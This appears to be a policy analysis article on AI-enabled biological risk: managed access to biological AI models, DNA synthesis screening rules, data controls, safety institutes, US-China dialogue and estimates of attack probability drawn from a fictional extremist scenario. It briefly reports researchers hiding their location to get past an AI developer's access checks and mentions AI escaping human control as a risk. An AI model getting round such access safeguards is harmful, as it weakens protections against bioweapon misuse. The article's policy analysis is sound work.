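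The framework would have covered only part of KILL-9's software. A general tool for predicting protein structures would probably count as low risk and stay open to most people. The group would more likely have faced questions about tools that predict how pathogens interact with their hosts, which are among the types that Carter and Butchello want developers to assess for misuse. Its members would have had to identify themselves and perhaps document a project, which would have given the developer a chance to refuse and left investigators a record. But such checks examine credentials, and KILL-9 included trained virologists, who might have passed. The checks also cannot restrict access to a model already released in full, since nobody can recall the copies.

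### How a vaccine laboratory would apply

Suppose a small university laboratory is working on a vaccine and wants a tool that predicts the immune response to different candidates. The tool's developer has placed it at level 3.

For hosted access, a researcher registers with a university email address, and the developer confirms that the university exists and that the researcher belongs to it. If the developer has never heard of the university, a website or other public information may be enough.

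If the laboratory instead wanted to download the model, perhaps to adapt it to its own data, the developer would verify the researcher's identity more carefully, for example by video call or with an official identity document. It would look for publications or other signs that the researcher belonged to the scientific community, and ask why the laboratory needed the tool. The licence would forbid the laboratory from passing the model on.

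A download at level 4 would also require evidence of a specific project. The developer could ask for grant documents or proof of the university's oversight, or speak to a colleague who knows the plans. Many DNA makers demand more than this for their most sensitive orders, which often need a signature from the customer's biosafety officer.

After approval, the developer of a hosted tool can still monitor the number and pattern of a laboratory's requests, and contact the laboratory if something looks odd. A surge in requests might only mean that a new doctoral student has arrived, so the developer has to ask before drawing conclusions.

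Some of the proposed controls on access to biological data and AI models are already routine. GISAID, a database that scientists use to share influenza genomes, requires users to register and accept its terms. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3 online but gives the model's weights only to people who can show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation.

### Anthropic's approach with Mythos 5.2

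Anthropic applies a similar idea to a general chatbot. Its November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes two versions of the same model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply to use Mythos.

The vaccine laboratory could therefore use Fable without approval and apply for Mythos if the safeguards interfered with its research. Under NTI's framework, a user who fails the checks for a riskier tool doesn't get that tool at all. Anthropic's approach makes more sense for a chatbot, because most users never ask about pathogens.

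It also relies on software to recognise a dangerous request from an ordinary user. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) consider such filters a poor fit for biology, where nobody can reliably predict what a new design will do. They propose three levels of identity checks modelled on banks' anti-money-laundering rules.

Anthropic also decides for itself which organisations to approve, and it does not serve some countries. A legitimate vaccine researcher in one of those countries has no proper way to apply. The scientists in the five cases Anthropic disclosed had hidden their location for this reason.

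### Objections from open science and equity

Managed access was the safeguard the Munich participants liked best, but it conflicts with biology's tradition of open sharing. Many journals and funders require authors to release their data and tools, and several people told Carter and Butchello they had needed to negotiate with publishers over what to hold back.

Carter and Butchello reply that an open model isn't necessarily accessible, because running a large model takes powerful computers and technical skill. A hosted version with a simple interface may therefore reach more scientists than a free download. They also want developers to accept peer review and further development as good reasons for giving someone the full model. This answers much of the objection, though reviewers would still have to ask permission, possibly from the author whose work they wanted to criticise.

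The equity objection is harder to answer. Legitimacy checks tend to favour people at famous, well-funded institutions over those at new or poor ones, particularly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Carter and Butchello recommend flexible criteria, and people they consulted suggested human reviewers and free or cheap access. These suggestions are sensible but expensive, and the academic groups that build many of the tools often cannot pay someone to assess applications, especially once a grant ends and a tool's developers have moved on.

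Shared platforms could spread the cost, and CEPI has already committed to one for its own biological AI tools. But a platform needs users who trust whoever runs it. Foreign scientists might avoid one run by the US government, and one person told Carter and Butchello that some researchers might not want to identify themselves, fearing their interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

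### The law on DNA synthesis screening

KILL-9 also had to buy custom-made DNA, which it did by posing as a start-up. Screening at the point of sale is meant to catch customers like that.

The United States introduced screening as a condition of federal research funding in April 2024. In May 2025 an executive order told agencies to revise or replace those rules, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains on the health department's website. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

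Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen orders, verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test whether suppliers meet them. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect only in October 2027.

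Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a summary of reporting by *Science*. He was less sure that NIST would get the money to do the work in time. Supporters also accept that no screening system catches everything.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories and companies, so it would not have applied to a private start-up like the one KILL-9 pretended to be. A supplier with both covered and uncovered customers may choose to screen them all, but doesn't have to. NTI therefore wants Congress to cover every supplier. The Senate bill, S. 3741, would require binding regulations within a year of enactment, according to Congress Docket, and the House has its own bill. In mid-November, NTI hoped that the sponsors would merge the two bills and that the next Congress, which begins in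 January 2027, would pass the result.

Many in the industry also want a law, because it would stop competitors from gaining an advantage by skipping screening. GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* calls for suppliers to keep order records so that investigators can trace a threat to its source. Such records might not have deterred people hoping for the end of the world, but could have helped the authorities find them.

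The British government issued voluntary screening guidance for suppliers and their customers in October 2024. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would put binding obligations on suppliers, but such a proposal becomes law only if the European Parliament and the member states agree to it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread screening faster than diplomacy, because foreign suppliers that want to sell to American laboratories would have to comply.

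### Controls on biological data

The Munich participants mostly opposed controls on training data, but the idea has since gained support, mainly in a narrower form that leaves most biological data open.

In February 2026, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels, with stricter access for riskier data. According to OODA Loop's *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, more than 100 researchers have endorsed a framework that would treat certain infectious-disease data much as hospitals treat sensitive health records. Yassif describes this as growing momentum for an idea that NTI has championed.

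The participants' main objection was that too much data was already public. Supporters can accept that and still want to protect new data, because nobody can take back a risky dataset once it is published. As one developer told Carter and Butchello, a biological AI model is essentially a condensed form of the data behind it, so managed access to a model achieves less if anyone with enough computing power can train an equivalent from public data.

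The objection about slowing medicine is harder to dismiss. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) considers how the proposed levels might have worked in early 2020, when scientists began designing vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genome. Researchers shared millions of COVID-19 genomes through GISAID even though they had to register, which partly answers the objection. But registration is a light check, and a system that required project documents might have taken longer. Any serious version of the controls would need a quick procedure for emergencies.

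It is also unclear how much the controls would achieve. BlueDot Impact's *Build biological data access controls to delay the development of high-risk biodesign* argues that they could cause a meaningful delay but that nobody is doing the research to confirm it.

Data controls received more prominent backing in August 2026 from *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026). It recommends a federal office to oversee biological data, tighter access to high-risk datasets and more openness from AI developers about the biological data they use. Elizabeth Cameron, who took part in the Munich exercise, was a contributing author, and Ernest Moniz, who co-chaired the exercise, was an adviser. Their views on data controls at Munich are not public, so their involvement in the report isn't evidence that they changed their minds.

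The federal office was still a proposal, and the government was putting more effort into using data than restricting it. The White House's Genesis Mission, announced in late 2025, aims to train AI systems on enormous scientific datasets. Using scientific data this way is compatible with restricting some of it if the restricted portion stays small, which depends on scientists agreeing on what belongs in it.

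### National AI safety institutes

The second recommendation is that governments set up AI safety and security institutes with expertise in biology. These would organise the research on guardrails, test the safeguards that companies propose and use information from intelligence agencies to make the tests realistic. Severance and colleagues suggest that independent testing might reduce the need for restrictive regulation.

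An institute of this kind would not normally see what individual users were doing, so it could have helped against KILL-9 only before the scenario began. It would have had to find that a tool was easy to misuse and persuade the developer to act.

Britain and the United States had AI safety institutes before the exercise, and both governments renamed theirs in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute on 14 February, the day after the exercise, and the technology secretary promoted the change at the Munich conference. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. Both still work on biological risks.

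The main question in the United States is now what powers such a body should have. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want mandatory biosecurity tests before companies release high-risk systems, monitoring for misuse afterwards, and a federal body such as CAISI to set the standards. Their proposal goes further than that of Severance and colleagues, who mostly describe an institute that tests and advises.

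Testing also requires developers and the government to cooperate. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) notes that developers need threat information from the government to build useful safeguards, and that officials need access to developers' advanced models to understand what the models can do.

### A global platform and the US-China talks

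The third recommendation is a global platform, such as NTI's own AIxBio Global Forum, where developers, scientists and officials would agree on good practice. A safeguard that only one government requires has limited value, because KILL-9 could have used a tool from any country with an internet connection.

NTI took the forum's statement on biosecurity risks to the BWC talks in August 2025, where it planned a side event for governments and industry on how they should address those risks. Side events let diplomats hear proposals but do not commit anyone to them. The talks were about strengthening the convention, which still had no verification system in December 2026.

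Other unofficial groups were working on the same problem. One was the AIxBio working group of the INHR/CNAS trilateral dialogue, which the Washington think tank CNAS helps to run. In 2025 the group met experts in Geneva and Shanghai and drafted recommendations for governments. Its members took part as individuals, which lets people from rival countries speak more freely but also lets their governments ignore the result.

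The most important official contacts were between the United States and China. In NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published for the presidents' meeting in September 2026, Nathan Paxton warned that suspicion could be as dangerous as the technology. Because American leaders were talking about keeping their lead in AI and shutting China out, China might conclude that the United States also wanted an advantage in biological weapons and seek one too, even if neither country had planned such a programme. Either side would find it hard to prove its good intentions, since the same tools serve medicine and weapons.

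After that meeting the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Donald Trump said afterwards that they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, so it is unclear whether biology is among the subjects. The channel could be useful in an outbreak of suspicious origin if the two governments chose to use it for that. In August, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues had recommended a dialogue with China specifically on AI-enabled biotechnology, like earlier ones on nuclear terrorism.

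Unlike NTI's forum, the US-China dialogue is official, as the Munich participants wanted, but it involves only two countries.

### Using AI for defence

The last recommendation is to use AI against biological threats. Health agencies would use it to spot outbreaks early and tell whether a pathogen was engineered, drug companies to develop vaccines and treatments faster, and intelligence agencies to look for suspicious patterns in purchases, payments and communications.

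The third use might have exposed KILL-9 before the attack, since a new company buying laboratory supplies leaves records. It would be difficult to do well, because genuine biotechnology start-ups also have no track record and buy similar supplies, and each false alarm would mean investigating innocent scientists.

By the summer of 2026 much of this was still to be done. In July the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense called for investment in AI for disease surveillance, vaccine development and tracing the source of an attack. In August The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reported that the administration was reviving biosecurity work after earlier cuts to the departments responsible.

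Organisations represented at Munich also continued to run exercises. In June 2026 CEPI, RAND and Brown University's Pandemic Center held one in Malaysia called The 100 Days Mission Under Pressure. CEPI's *New models of health-defence collaboration* describes the exercise, which brought together health and defence leaders from four continents to work out what each could contribute to making vaccines and treatments quickly. The Munich scenario had skipped almost all of the period in which these would be made.

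### The case for putting defence first

Some experts would prioritise defence above everything else because they expect prevention to fail. Kaelber, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, doubts that slowing down the leading models or strengthening their safeguards would do much to prevent biological threats. He argues that other AI tools matter more than chatbots for designing biological products, and that any restriction on those tools would sacrifice large medical benefits. He also thinks AI cannot yet invent an entirely new virus. He therefore wants the "cornerstone" of defence to be the ability to stop pandemics of known viruses, with a few AI-specific measures added.

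Better surveillance and faster vaccines have a large practical advantage. They would also save lives in a natural pandemic, whereas managed access helps only if somebody tries to misuse a tool. In the article by 王, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers DNA synthesis screening necessary but only one measure among many. She wants more money for vaccines and hospitals whatever the cause of the next pandemic.

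Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has warned about engineered pandemics for years, agrees in *Why bioweapons are impossible to avoid* (2026) that countries must prepare for prevention to fail, but he has much less faith in vaccines. He thinks much of the medical and political establishment wrongly assumes that defences that work against natural evolution would also work against a competent attacker. In earlier work, he favoured protection that does not depend on knowing the pathogen, such as good masks for essential workers and cleaner indoor air.

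Esvelt still supports prevention, since he also welcomed the new American screening policy. The choice is mostly about where to put money and political effort. Screening and managed access mainly burden companies and researchers, while vaccine factories and hospital capacity need public money every year, including the years when nothing happens. Governments provided that money after COVID-19 and then began to cut it.

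The Munich scenario supports the case for early vaccines better than the case for extra ventilators, since an early vaccine could have saved far more people. The fictional virus is a modified form of a known one, which is the sort of threat Kaelber has in mind. This similarity would have helped only if somebody had already begun work on vaccines for related viruses. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend developing prototype vaccines in advance for the virus families most likely to cause a major epidemic.

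## Press coverage to November 2026 and estimates of how likely such an attack is

NTI's own web page for the report by Severance and colleagues opens with "Imagine this" and gives the numbers of cases and deaths before explaining that the scenario is fictional. In the report's foreword, Moniz and Ischinger complain that popular debate offers a false choice between AI evangelists and AI pessimists. They wanted a more balanced discussion, but the scenario's 60 million deaths are easier to fit into a news story.

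### Euronews in December 2025 and The Telegraph in November 2026

Galvin covered the report for Euronews in *Extremists could use AI to make bioweapons capable of sparking future pandemics* and got the main facts right. She described the scenario as hypothetical, named both organisers and mentioned the participants' wish to avoid "undue constraints" on science.

Her article makes the group sound more specialised than it was. The headline refers to "tech experts" and the text describes leading experts in technology and counter-terrorism, but most participants came from security policy or public health.

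Galvin's omissions matter more. She doesn't mention that participants disagreed about practical skill and materials, or that several of them assumed such an attack was unlikely. She also doesn't mention that the fictional extremists are wealthy and include trained virologists, so a reader could easily picture amateurs with a chatbot. Following NTI's account, she reports that "existing and emerging" tools could be used to create such a pathogen, but this phrase doesn't distinguish an attack that is possible now from one that needs tools nobody has built.

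The Telegraph wrote about the scenario in November 2026, 21 months after the exercise and 11 months after NTI published its report, so a reader could take it for new research, particularly if somebody called it a "study". Calling the attackers a "splinter group" could also mislead, because it implies that they broke away from a larger organisation, while NTI describes them in its summary simply as an extremist group. "Respiratory virus" fits the way the neo-enterovirus spreads, through droplets, but suggests something like influenza, whereas the fictional patients die because the virus paralyses them. Galvin's wording avoids all of these problems.

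It is also easy to confuse the exercise with FP Analytics' 2024 simulation, "Fighting 'Smart' Pandemics", which also dealt with AI.

### Why the story returned in autumn 2026

AI and biological weapons had become a much bigger story, although nothing about the exercise had changed. News of the Stanford viruses came in August, and Guerra called them a warning. The same month, Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) quoted Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's response to COVID-19, on how little separates work on gene therapies from making a virus more harmful. Jha has relevant experience but also a commercial interest, since he has since founded a company that aims to detect biological threats. Axios added that experts hotly debate the size of the risk.

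On 3 September, *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) quoted a Google DeepMind researcher who had told the Financial Times that the information AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon". Anthropic disclosed its five cases of possible misuse that month. At the end of September, IBTimes UK's *Bill Gates Issues a Chilling Warning* (2026) had the words "cause a billion deaths" in its headline, although Gates was asking for safeguards that would not significantly slow AI development. A Lancet study and the MI5 speech came within two days of each other in October, and the new American rules on DNA synthesis came out in the same month as The Telegraph's article. These events and reports probably explain why an old exercise seemed topical again.

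MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* ("The day AI gives rise to biological weapons") reported that quite a few scientists considered the existing safeguards sufficient.

### Why the figure of 60 million has no probability attached

A probability needs a defined event, a period of time and a number. "Plausible" can be used without any of these, as can most of the phrases that journalists and campaigners use. For example, the vaccine alliance Gavi writes in *Preparing for AI-Enabled Bioweapons* that AI has made such threats "exponentially greater", which indicates that the risk has grown but not from what level.

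The 60 million deaths are the output of a disease model, not a forecast, and the exercise's designers chose several of the model's most important inputs. If they had made 5 per cent of infections severe instead of 10, the same epidemic would have killed roughly half as many people or fewer.

The likelihood of such a disaster depends on how often a capable group tries, how often it succeeds in making the virus it wants, how often the authorities fail to stop it and how often the virus then spreads around the world. The Munich organisers in effect set each of these chances to 100 per cent because they wanted participants to discuss the consequences.

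Some journalists do distinguish a plausible scenario from a likely one. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), an article about AI's growing grasp of human biological vulnerabilities, described its scenario as not likely, "simply a plausible one". Forecasters deal with the problem by usually asking for the chance of any event above a certain number of deaths, rather than the chance of a single detailed scenario. Such a question would cover KILL-9's attack and every variation on it.

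### What experts told the Forecasting Research Institute

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records. The median expert gave a 0.3 per cent yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. When the researchers asked what the chance would be if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of practical problem-solving, the median answer rose to 1.5 per cent.

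Most of the experts did not expect AI to do this before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by spring 2025. That July, Perrigo (2025) therefore told Time's readers in *In the Loop* that human-caused pandemics might be "five times more likely" than a year earlier. A constant yearly risk of 0.3 per cent amounts to about a 3 per cent chance over ten years, and a constant yearly risk of 1.5 per cent to about 14 per cent.

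The fivefold increase depends on a test score being a good guide to what people can do with AI in a laboratory. The laboratory trial with beginners gives some reason to doubt this, though it is weak evidence about trained scientists.

The median expert in the survey expected the risk to fall back to about 0.4 per cent with mandatory screening of DNA orders and strong protections on AI models. The toll in the Munich exercise is 600 times the survey's threshold, so the survey cannot be used to estimate the probability of a disaster of that size.

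### A model of attacks by individuals

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti of the research non-profit GovAI estimated the risk in steps, considering only individuals and very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. He used past attacks, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and expert interviews.

His model starts with about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 200 million others. For each group he estimates how many could make a virus, how many of those the authorities would stop and how many would try in a given year. He then assumes that about one attack in five would grow into an epidemic, and that such an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people.

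He compares this baseline with a future in which AI enables an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus and helps people produce attack plans that a panel of experts would judge satisfactory. The number of people able to carry out an attack rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises less steeply, by a factor of seven, because Righetti assumes that the newly capable people are much less likely to try than biologists with doctorates. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates.

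| | Yearly chance, baseline | Yearly chance with AI help | Expected deaths a year, baseline | Expected deaths a year with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Reviewers' median | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The figures in brackets are 90 per cent ranges. Expected deaths are an average over many possible years, nearly all of which would have no such epidemic. The figure of 14,000 is lower than the 25,000 obtained by multiplying 1 per cent by 2.5 million, probably because Righetti ran the model many times with inputs drawn from wide ranges, and the midpoints of the results need not multiply exactly.

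The upper end of his range for deaths with AI help is about 250 times the lower end. Much of that uncertainty is unavoidable. For instance, he assumes that roughly 0.3 in every million capable biologists with doctorates would attempt an attack in a given year. There have been so few real attacks that nobody can easily show whether this figure is ten times too high or too low.

The laboratory trial has since tested something close to his first threshold. It found no significant gain, but its wide uncertainty range just includes an increase of ten percentage points. Even a gain that large would not have shown that AI had crossed the threshold, because the core tasks were only part of making a virus.

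KILL-9 fits this model poorly because it is well funded. The death toll in the Munich exercise is also six times the top of Righetti's range for a single epidemic, which runs from 100,000 to 10 million. He considers a worse case, in which AI also helps people discover dangerous viruses. That raises the expected toll to 50,000 deaths a year, with a range from 3,000 to 984,000.

Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths a year in his main AI case at about $100 billion. That would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and he thinks it would probably justify some targeted safeguards.

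### The Lancet Commission and other estimates for AI as a whole

Headlines in October 2026 focused on human extinction. The Lancet Commission on 21st-century global threats to health presented its findings in Berlin on 11 October, according to World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, describes them as the result of a three-year effort. The commission examined 17 threats, including pandemics and obesity, but Euronews led with the most dramatic one in *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026).

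The science writer Julian Cribb gives a fuller account in *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn* (2026). He writes that the commission looked at the years from 2025 to 2100, and that the dangers it classed under malicious AI included engineered pathogens, attacks on governments and financial systems, and AI that escapes human control. According to Cribb, the forecasters collectively estimated the risk of extinction at 10 per cent, and some AI experts put it much higher.

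That estimate is therefore not the probability of a biological attack. If it covers the whole period to 2100, it is equivalent to about 0.14 per cent a year, almost the same as Righetti's baseline for an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people. The two numbers cover different causes, so they don't contradict each other, and neither should be used to confirm the other.

Cribb quotes the commission's conclusion that the risk combines "a potentially immense consequence with a probability that is much less than one", and reports that the commission called this conclusion "tenuous". Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) quotes a statement that the likelihood of both dangers "remains low".

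Another survey, by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, gave higher estimates for a much shorter period. According to Axios, 272 researchers put the chance that AI-enabled weapons and similar capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 12 per cent, even with efforts to reduce the risk. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could count.

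The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe far more strictly, as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of such an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 10 per cent, assuming AI advances rapidly by 2030. The pandemic in the Munich exercise kills less than 1 per cent of the population, so it would not meet this definition.

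### Whether engineered pandemics get too much attention

An article in Time welcomes AI companies' work on pandemics but criticises a narrow focus on the "lone wolf virus terrorist". It argues that this focus leaves threats from states and terrorist groups too little examined, and that preparing for a pandemic virus does not adequately prepare for other weapons. Aum Shinrikyo's history gives the second point some support, since the group killed people with a chemical weapon after its biological programme had failed.

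The usual reply is that a very rare event can still account for most of the expected harm if its toll is high enough. As an invented example, suppose that a small chemical or biological attack happens every two years on average and kills 20 people, which averages 10 deaths a year. Suppose also that an engineered pandemic has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year and would kill 10 million people. Its average toll would be 1,000 deaths a year, a hundred times as many, even though the chance of having no such pandemic in 50 years would be 99.5 per cent.

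This argument's weakness is that its answer depends on a probability nobody can measure. If the pandemic's chance were one in a million instead, the two threats would have the same average toll. Fifty years without such a pandemic would not show which figure was right, because that outcome is almost certain in both cases.

The size of a threat is also a poor guide to how much good a precaution would do. In the same example, halving the number of small attacks would save five lives a year. Cutting the pandemic risk by 1 per cent would save ten lives a year if the chance were one in 10,000, but only one life every ten years if it were one in a million. Policymakers therefore need to estimate how well each measure works before they decide to put pandemics first.

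The reply is a reasonable defence of paying attention to pandemics, but it does not justify concentrating on lone attackers. That part of the criticism applies more to Righetti's model than to the Munich scenario, whose attackers are an organised group. Righetti calls lone attackers "just one narrow" part of the problem and wants separate analyses of anthrax and of misuse by states.
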